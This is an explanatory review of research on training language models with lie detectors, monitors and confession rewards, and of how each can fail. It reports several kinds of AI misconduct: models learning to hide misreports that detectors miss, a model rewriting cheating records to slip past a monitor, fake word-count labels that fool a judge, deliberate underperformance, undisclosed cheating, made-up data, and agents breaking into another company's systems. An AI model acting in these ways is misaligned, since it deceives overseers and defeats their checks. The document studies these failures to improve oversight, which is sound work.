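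Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap to exploration. Under GRPO, the model learns which of its own responses score best, whereas under DPO it learns from one fixed pair of responses per prompt and gets no feedback on its own. DPO is therefore the safer choice with an imperfect detector, but developers have a reason to prefer methods that let a model learn from its own attempts, because they usually train it better.

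### When a misreport pays

Suppose that the detector catches every misreport with the same probability $t$. A misreport is then worth, on average,

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

The truth is worth 1, so misreporting is worth more only when $t$ is below one-third. Cundy and Gleave use the same expression to compare their detector with random checks. Models trained with detectors that caught not far from 70% of misreports still misreported most of the time, although by this calculation a misreport would be worth only −0.1 on average at a 70% detection rate.

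The calculation fails because a detector gives the same response the same score every time, so detection is not random. If it catches 70% of misreports, it consistently misses the other 30%, and each of those earns the model 2 points. A model that learns to favour those misreports is caught much less often than the 70% the developer measured.

How strongly must the model favour them before misreporting pays? Let $k$ be the factor by which training raises the odds of a missed misreport relative to a caught one. The share that the detector catches falls from $t$ to

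$$\frac{t}{t + k(1-t)},$$

and this is below one-third when

$$k > \frac{2t}{1-t}.$$

The factor is about 4.7 at a detection rate of 70%, 18 at 90% and 198 at 99%. The model must be much more selective when the detector is better, but at any detection rate below 100%, a perfectly selective model still earns 2 points for each misreport.

A heavier penalty has a similar limitation. If a flagged misreport lost 10 points instead of 1, the factor at 70% would rise from 4.7 to about 26, but a missed misreport would still be worth 2. Under the deterrence rule, a penalty should exceed $g/q$, the gain from a falsehood divided by the chance of catching it. Here, $q$ should therefore be the detection rate for the misreports the model ends up making, which may be far below the rate for those the developer used to test the detector.

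### Why accurate detectors still worked

A misreport that the detector misses always earns more reward than the truth, so something else must explain the honesty at high detection rates. One restraint is the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. GRPO subtracts $\beta$ times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of a missed misreport against the truth by $e^{1/\beta}$, because the missed misreport earns 1 more in reward.

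Suppose that the reference model gives an undetected misreport on 2% of prompts and tells the truth on the rest. The best policy would then misreport on about 13% of prompts with $\beta = 0.5$ and on more than 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. The experiments show the same tendency at a detection rate of about 68%. Roughly 90% of responses were undetected misreports when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and the rate fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. The value of $\beta$ made no significant difference to the models trained with DPO.

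The tie cannot explain everything, though, because models trained with accurate detectors stayed mostly honest even at Cundy and Gleave's normal $\beta$ of 0.1, which in theory is far too weak to keep a model honest. A more likely explanation is that the reward model never learned to recognise the misreports that the detector missed. About 62,000 conversations remain after the detector's share is set aside. A detector that catches 70% of misreports leaves about 18,500 missed ones for the reward model to learn from, while one that catches 99% leaves about 600.

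To test this, Cundy and Gleave built a stronger reward model by training it on the exact value of each response instead of on noisy comparisons. Models trained with it needed a detection rate of about 75% to stay honest, compared with 60% for the ordinary reward model, which supports the explanation. But as the detection rate rose from 70% to 88%, the share of misreports missed by the detector that the stronger reward model could recognise fell fairly gradually, from about 55% to 35%, while the trained model's misreports fell from about 90% of responses to 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the first decline alone could cause the second.

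If the explanation is even partly right, the honesty in these experiments depended on the reward model failing to learn a distinction present in its data. A more capable reward model might learn it from fewer examples, and larger models would then conceal more.

### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. With detectors that caught 99% of misreports, undetected misreports fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The Llama trend was robust at detection rates of 80% and above. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

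The fear about reward models was partly justified. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models more reliably scored undetected misreports above honest responses. But the larger models' more honest starting point outweighed this. They misreported less after the supervised fine-tuning that every model received before reinforcement learning, and the KL penalty then kept them close to that starting point. In a statistical analysis of the runs, the starting model's rate of undetected misreports usually predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preferences did.

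The improvement may therefore not carry over to a large model that starts out dishonest, since the same penalty would keep it close to its original dishonest behavior. The improvement may also weaken under heavier training. Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted the penalty so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point, a KL divergence of 0.15. That is twice the figure they cite for one published training run, but they acknowledge that very aggressive training could move a model further.

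The 14% figure is also uncertain. To compare runs, the researchers counted a misreport as detected only if the detector scored it above 0.999. In the first study, that cutoff caught only about 80% of misreports, so the 14% probably includes some that the more sensitive detector used in training would have flagged. The judge model agreed with human labels on 86% of responses, so its error rate was as large as the rate it was used to measure. The trend across sizes is more reliable than the rate at any one size.

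### Detectors trained on other material

Both studies made detection easy by training the detector on the same kind of conversation it was later used on. A developer without labelled examples of the lies at issue has to train the detector on something else. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two substitutes, the MASK examples and a set of 612 simple true and false statements, and measured how many honest responses each detector flagged at a cutoff that caught 90% of misreports.

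| Detector's training data | Honest Llama responses flagged | Honest Qwen responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of conversation | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple statements | 14% | – |

The trained models were about as honest with the substitute detectors as with the original, but the detectors differ in the cost of expert review. If 5% of responses are misreports, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.3% of honest responses sends about 5% of all responses to an expert. A detector that catches as many but wrongly flags 67% of honest responses sends 68%, and the developer might as well have experts review everything.

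A subtler mismatch had similar effects. The original detector learned from responses written by other, larger models. When the researchers set it to catch a high share of lies and applied it to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's responses, it wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful ones. Training the detector on the Llama model's own responses largely solved this. But reinforcement learning changes how a model writes, so a detector that is accurate at the start of training may become less accurate later.

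A developer can avoid paying for expert review by giving every flagged response −1, whether or not it is true. With 60,000 pairs and a detector that catches 80% of misreports and wrongly flags 1% of truthful responses, this saves 48,600 expert reviews. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this version produced models about as honest as those trained with expert review, with undetected misreports at roughly 10–20% when the detection rate was at least 90%. The result held even when a MASK detector wrongly flagged as many as half of the truthful responses.

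Cundy and Gleave's earlier results were less reassuring. Misreports became more common again at detection rates above 90%, with one run much more deceptive than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false alarms give the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector. Penalizing every flag, true or false, also rewards honest answers for not being flagged, which is a different aim from making answers more honest. Neither study measured how this affects the model's usefulness on other tasks.

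### The missing honest mistakes

The prompt in these experiments always contains the facts, so the model never misreports out of ignorance, and a careful reader can identify every misreport without a probe. The results show how a model responds to a penalty on detected misreports, but not what the same penalty would do on questions where the model might be sincerely wrong.

The reward values suggest that even a perfect lie detector would leave a developer rewarding sincere falsehoods that please people. If a model sincerely gives a false answer and the cheap reviewer likes it, the detector will not flag the answer, because the model isn't lying, and the answer earns 2 points. A model that comes to believe its own misreports, the strategic delusion that *Truthful AI* describes, would therefore move from −1 to +2.

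Random expert checks would close both this gap and the one that allows concealment. If experts review a random share $c$ of the responses that the detector did not flag, and give −1 to any that are false, a falsehood that always escapes the detector has an expected reward of $2 - 3c$. It is no longer advantageous when $c$ exceeds one-third. The model can't learn which falsehoods will escape the experts, because the responses they review are chosen at random.

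A heavier penalty helps here. If an answer loses 10 points when an expert confirms that it is false, the necessary share drops from 33% to about 8%. But the penalty would also apply to errors made from ignorance, and very high penalties have taught models to claim ignorance about questions they can answer. A designer could apply the full penalty only where a separate test shows that the model knew the truth, and a smaller one otherwise. The smaller penalty would still have to outweigh the 2 points that a pleasing falsehood earns when nobody checks it.

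Cundy and Gleave calculate that a detector makes much better use of expert time than random checks when misreports are uncommon, but may do no better when half of all responses are misreports. A sensible design would use the detector to find most misreports and random checks to remove the advantage of the misreports it misses.

### Learning what the grader wants

Even a model that stops misreporting throughout training may have learned only that graders dislike misreports, not to be honest. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in OpenAI's o3. They used checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

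An honest model and one that pursues the grader's approval behave identically while the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

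| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. On average across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training, so the trend seems specific to graders.

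In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with one trained to cheat on tests of its code. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. Training that rewards fooling a check may therefore make a model more attentive to checks in general, which is a reason to worry about rewarding undetected misreports even on unimportant questions.

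These results come from checkpoints that no company would release as they stand, and the size of the trend varied between tests. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the earlier checkpoint keep its promises more often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. Comparing the two sets is still informative because both discuss honesty.

A misreport penalty may teach a model only that graders punish misreports. Such a model would have no reason to avoid them where it believes that nobody is checking or that the grader wants something else. Højmark and colleagues expect ordinary correction to work less well on such a model, since each correction may change its beliefs about one grader without changing its aim. A developer could use their method to test the finished model, by teaching one copy that graders punish misreports and another that graders reward pleasing answers. A large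 difference in the copies' misreport rates would show that the model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader wants.

### Checking for concealment

Fewer flags from the detector used in training are poor evidence of honesty. In Cundy and Gleave's run with the 57% detector, almost every response scored below the cutoff that had applied in training, although 93% of the responses were misreports. A developer needs measurements that respond differently to honesty and to its imitations. If each check worked perfectly, the results after training would look like this:

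| Measurement | Honesty | Concealment | Loss of the true belief | False claims of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the training detector | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| False statements that people find | Fall | Stay high | Stay high | Fall |
| Right answers to neutral questions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fall | Unchanged or fall |
| "I don't know" on questions the original model could answer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |

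The most direct check is for people to verify a random sample of the answers the detector passed, without seeing its scores. If 1% of those answers are misreports, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The developer can also use the verified misreports to measure the detection rate again on the trained model. A detector that caught 90% of misreports before training and catches 40% afterwards no longer works as a deterrent, even if it raises few flags.

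The next check is a detector that was not used in training. Sometimes the old detector with a new cutoff is enough to raise suspicion. Many of the misreports from the 57% run passed the training cutoff but still scored well above honest responses, so a lower cutoff would have caught them, though it would also have flagged more honest responses. A different kind of detector is a more independent check, especially one that reads the prompt and the answer instead of the activations.

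The held-out detector may look better than it is if it is tested on models that were only instructed to lie. *Did you lie* (2026) tested four detectors: one that reads the model's written reasoning, two activation probes, and one that uses output probabilities. On 31 models instructed to lie, all four did better with more capable models. The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on 13 models trained to lie. A model that has been rewarded for undetected misreports is probably more like those 13, so a developer should test the held-out detector on models trained to lie.

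The developer should ask both the original and the trained model neutral questions. If only the original answers correctly, the trained model has either lost the fact or learned to hide it, and rewording the question or fitting a new probe may help tell which. For the last row of the table, the developer needs a set of questions that the original model answered correctly every time. The trained model's abstentions on those questions directly measure false claims of ignorance, which would otherwise look like an improvement in both honesty and caution.

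These checks stay informative only if the developer doesn't keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose an audit misses concealment 20% of the time. If every training run produces a concealing model, the chance that at least one of the first five passes is 67%. Choosing between runs by their audit results applies much the same pressure as including those results in the reward would.

### What laboratories say about training against monitors

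In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi argues against training on any monitor, which would seem to rule out using a lie detector even to choose which answers an expert sees. The evidence for such a strict rule is mixed. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier findings on written reasoning as inconsistent, since training damaged monitoring in some experiments but not in others.

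Anthropic's stated practice is close to the strict position. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that the company does not train against monitors that read the model's reasoning or activations, with two exceptions. Filters with access to the reasoning of earlier models helped select some of the fine-tuning data. A technical error also gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The company is unsure how much the error affected the model's reasoning.

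The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after discovering a smaller, separate error of the same kind in one of them. A policy of keeping monitors out of training works only if engineers implement it correctly, and outsiders can rarely check whether they have.

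When a monitor or an audit reveals a problem, Anthropic tries to fix it without training on the monitors themselves, so that they remain an independent check. The company builds a simple test that reproduces the problem, tries out remedies against that test, and draws the training data for the remedy from different situations. For one group of problems, including actions that exceeded the model's permissions, it also rewarded the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the task, so that a more covert version of the same behaviour would gain nothing. This removes the equivalent of the extra point that an undetected misreport earns in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

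Anthropic's own tests show that repeated feedback from a monitor can help a model hide cheating. The company took records of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every kind of cheating often enough for it to count as a severe issue. After as many as ten rounds in which the model could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the kinds of cheating no longer met that threshold. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistic for its own training because it does not train against this monitor. A developer who includes a monitor's verdicts in the reward gives the model less detailed feedback, but over many more rounds.

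Monitors that read activations are also becoming more valuable for auditing. OpenAI reports an increase in what it calls *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone might be grading or overseeing it, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the model's written text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. A developer with only one good probe therefore has to decide whether to use it in training or keep it for auditing. Cundy and Gleave advise holding another monitor in reserve, which is possible only if the developer has at least two.

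## Protecting admissions of error from penalty

A developer who doesn't want to use a detector in training can instead ask the model what it did wrong and reward a truthful reply, without changing the penalty for the wrong answer.

Models already make such admissions sometimes. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents built on five models cheated on a task. In 55% of them, the agent told the user at least part of what it had done, and in 34% it knew it had cheated and did not disclose it. Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

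### What an admission earns

Barak and colleagues use a hard programming problem to explain the incentive. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more. Suppose the cheat works and earns 1 point, and the developer then asks the model for a report. A judge believes a false denial half the time and accepts a true admission 90% of the time.

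The developer could let the report change the answer's score, so that the score drops to −1 if the model admits cheating or the judge detects a false denial. Or the developer could keep the answer's score unchanged and give a separate point for any report the judge accepts.

| The model's report | Total if the report can change the answer's score | Total if the report has its own score |
|---|---|---|
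| Admits cheating | −1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Denies cheating | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

In the first arrangement an admission can never earn more than a denial, since the worst a denial can bring is the same −1. In the second, the point for the answer appears in both rows and makes no difference. Admission earns more whenever

$$a > d,$$

where $a$ is the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. The judge doesn't have to be hard to fool, as long as the truth convinces it more often than the lie does.

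Barak and colleagues expect this to hold because a model that cheated can point to the evidence, and a judge can more easily check one stated fault than search a whole answer for faults. They also expect the most blatant cheating to be the easiest to prove, so models would admit deliberate misreports more readily than other errors.

### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report that lists every instruction and objective the answer should have met, including unstated ones, analyses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This scoring does not require a label showing whether the model really complied, so developers can use the method on tasks without an answer key.

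Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all runs, including those with nothing to confess. The model would then have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the runs, or 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

One experiment tested whether the method works with a poor judge. The trained model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. The trained model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge caught fewer and fewer failures. The same weak model judged the confessions, but even a judge that counts badly can recognise a miscount when a confession points it out. The confessions became more honest, until the trained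 model admitted nearly every failure.

In the experiment, false labels kept earning reward under this method, so the model learned to cheat and to confess to it. A person reading only the text would have been misled more often at the end of training than at the start.

In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after training, on tasks unlike those used in training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failed objective, whereas before training it had often said it was unsure. This is useful to a developer, but it may reflect greater thoroughness or decisiveness more than greater honesty.

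After training, the model made fewer full confessions on one test, which measures *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. In this test, the model reads that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. When it failed to confess fully, it usually admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Such a report is true but incomplete, and it makes a misreport look like an ignorance error. A developer who wanted to treat the two differently could not tell them apart from the report.

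OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. Barak and colleagues suggest adding confessions to all of the company's production reinforcement learning, which is possible because confession training does not need an answer key.

### Admitting what the model believes

OpenAI traced almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion. A model that believes the Java Trench is in the Pacific doesn't recognize its answer as an error, so most errors caused by ignorance go unreported.

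A developer might try to fix this by rewarding the model for admitting every error in the answer key. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) gives a reason not to. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The researchers then gave the model a goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal secret. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having such a goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and almost never confessed to a goal it did not have.

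The researchers repeated the training with very hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same false answer. In one version, the model learned to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, and most of the gain in honesty about secret goals disappeared. In the other, it learned to call the answer true, in line with its belief, and much of the gain returned. A developer who scores admissions against an answer key may therefore teach the model to deny statements it believes, which is closer to training it to misreport than to be honest. OpenAI's judge has no answer key, but a judge that knows more than the model could have the same effect.

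Li and colleagues also found that the training worked only if the model learned both to give the false answers and to admit them. When they supplied the false answers as text and trained only the admissions, the model revealed no details of its secret goals. The original model already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time, so the training had little dishonesty to remove. Teaching it to give false answers, without training admissions, cut that figure to 72%. Confession training may likewise add little to a model that is already candid, and ordinary training that rewards misreports could make a model less candid unless the developer trains admissions alongside it.

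The fine-tuned model still pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. It also became less likely to follow its developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, doing so in 61% of tests, down from 72%. Since the secret goals came from the developer's instructions, the model may have been candid about them partly because it had become less obedient, though Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause.

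### Keeping the penalty off the admission

An ordinary penalty applies to the whole answer, including any admission of error in it. If a model writes a wrong solution followed by "this doesn't work", training makes both the solution and the admission less likely.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects admissions of error, using a small Qwen model on puzzles that require combining four given numbers to make a target number. They first taught the model to report its failures, then rewarded it only for correct solutions. Over 20 repeats of the same training, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten of the trained models admitted more than the starting model did, and ten admitted less. With everything else held fixed, rounding differences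 in the computer's arithmetic moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%. When training ignores admissions, how often a model makes them seems to depend largely on chance.

The researchers then exempted the words of the admission from the penalty for the wrong solution. In three pairs of runs, this raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. The effect is in the expected direction, but three pairs is a small sample, and in larger experiments the exemption did not reliably make repeated runs more alike. Feng and colleagues had more success making runs alike by penalising the model, only on failed attempts, for drifting from its starting behaviour. This halved the spread between runs of the small model, though the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. For a larger Qwen model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and failures that ended in silence fell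 from 21% to 2%.

Rewarding admissions of error directly also worked, provided the model still made some. As with rewards for abstaining, training cannot reinforce a reply that never appears in the samples, so a developer should start rewarding admissions before other training removes them.

OpenAI keeps the two scores apart by making the confession a separate output, but the same parameters produce the confession and the answer, so training one can affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model writes its answer, so training the reporter cannot change the answer. Li and colleagues separated the two more crudely, by having a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 answer questions about the original's work. The copy detected secret goals almost as well, but it recovered fewer details and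 was more easily misled by a harmless cover story.

### Reporting without punishment in aviation and medicine

Aviation has adopted a similar principle. NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and removes names from the reports it receives. A pilot who promptly reports breaking a rule can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that gave pilots and air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they report incidents.

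Hospitals have also tried protecting admissions of error from penalty, because staff leave many mistakes unreported. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) cites a review from 2000 that estimated that 50% to 96% of medical adverse events went unreported. *Effects of a special continuous quality improvement in nursing* found that reports of adverse events rose significantly after a hospital introduced a liability-free reporting system. But the hospital also set up a quality improvement team, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from removing liability.

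Incident reports can rise without any new protection for the people who file them, and a shorter form may increase reporting as much as a promise of immunity. In *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, trainee doctors at one hospital filed 19 reports in the eight months before a safety course began and 44 in the eight months after. In *Electronic Clinical Safety Reporting System*, reports rose in every setting after new software was introduced, and one category rose from 5 to 160.

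Error reports can increase whether errors rise or fall. If a hospital's errors fall from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share that staff report rises from 10% to 25%, reports double from 100 to 200 even though the hospital has become safer. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, note that English regulators used reports to assess hospitals. If a regulator treats a high count as a sign of danger, a hospital has a reason to discourage reporting. Lowering a model's score when it admits errors creates a similar incentive against admitting them.

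Developers can avoid this ambiguity by testing a model on tasks where they already know which answers are wrong, and measuring the number of errors separately from the share the model admits.

Reports prevent errors only if someone acts on them. *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting* describes an intensive care unit for newborns that combined anonymous, non-punitive reporting with changes such as allowing handwritten prescriptions only in emergencies. Harmful events, including drug errors, became less common after the changes.

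These schemes usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. The American system protects pilots only for inadvertent violations, and the Danish law does not cover sabotage. Without such exclusions, a pilot could break a rule on purpose and then report it to avoid the penalty. Confessions have no such exclusion, and they are best at revealing deliberate misconduct. This difference is easier to accept because a confession does not cancel any penalty. If the grader catches the false answer on its own, the answer loses its points whatever the model says later.

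### Judges that miss faults and rewards that invite them

The condition $a > d$ can fail when a fault is subtle. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement, and a judge would notice the tampering only 1% of the time but would misunderstand and reject a true explanation of it 5% of the time. Concealment then succeeds 99% of the time and admission 95%, so training favours concealment. A model could also fill its report with small faults and leave out the serious one. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly about the objectives in its report without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They recommend also reading the model's written reasoning, which can reveal such problems. On several existing tests, a monitor that saw confessions did worse than one that saw the reasoning.

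A developer who receives an admission of cheating will want to repair the test that rewarded it. Hochberg, who models training as a form of natural selection, finds that removing the reward for cheating does not favour concealment in the way that penalising detected cheating can. But he warns that developers repair the flaws their monitors reveal, which may favour cheating that the monitors miss. Confessions could have the same effect, because if developers fix every loophole that models admit to using, the loopholes that still earn reward will be those that models don't admit to.

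Rewarding admissions too heavily can encourage a model to make mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and each admitted error earns 3, a model that makes a mistake and admits it gains 2 points, more than it would for a right answer. OpenAI avoids this by rewarding an accurate report whether or not it lists a fault, and by applying that reward only to the report. Goodfire's reward for rewritten claims had a related weakness, since the model could also earn it by withdrawing true claims that the probe had flagged by mistake.

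Overpayment is harder to avoid when the admission replaces the answer, as when a model reports that a task is impossible. Hochberg calculates what such a report earns on average. If $r$ is the reward, $w$ the model's estimate of the chance that the task is impossible, and $\sigma$ the share of reports that the developer checks, it earns

$$r\,[1 - \sigma(1 - w)],$$

because a checked report earns nothing if the task turns out to be solvable.

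Suppose that honest work on a solvable task earns 0.7 after subtracting the effort, hidden cheating earns 0.6 on average, and $r$ is 0.8. With no checks, the model does best by declaring every task impossible. If the developer checks half of the reports, the model does best by working honestly when $w$ is below 14%, cheating when $w$ is between 14% and 50%, and reporting that the task is impossible when $w$ is above 50%. Checking 29% of reports eliminates the range in which cheating is the best choice. Even then, the model gives up on any task that it rates as more than about 14% likely to be impossible, and it could have solved many of those.

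Hochberg reports that OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task. The change follows a July 2026 test in which agents broke into another company's systems while looking for solutions to a set of tasks, many of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network trained on all tasks together, such a reward often failed to displace hidden cheating when it was introduced at the same time as a penalty, but nearly always succeeded when it was there from the start. The share of reports of broken tasks that a developer should check depends on how much reward a model gets from hidden cheating, which the developer cannot work out from the training monitor's flags alone.
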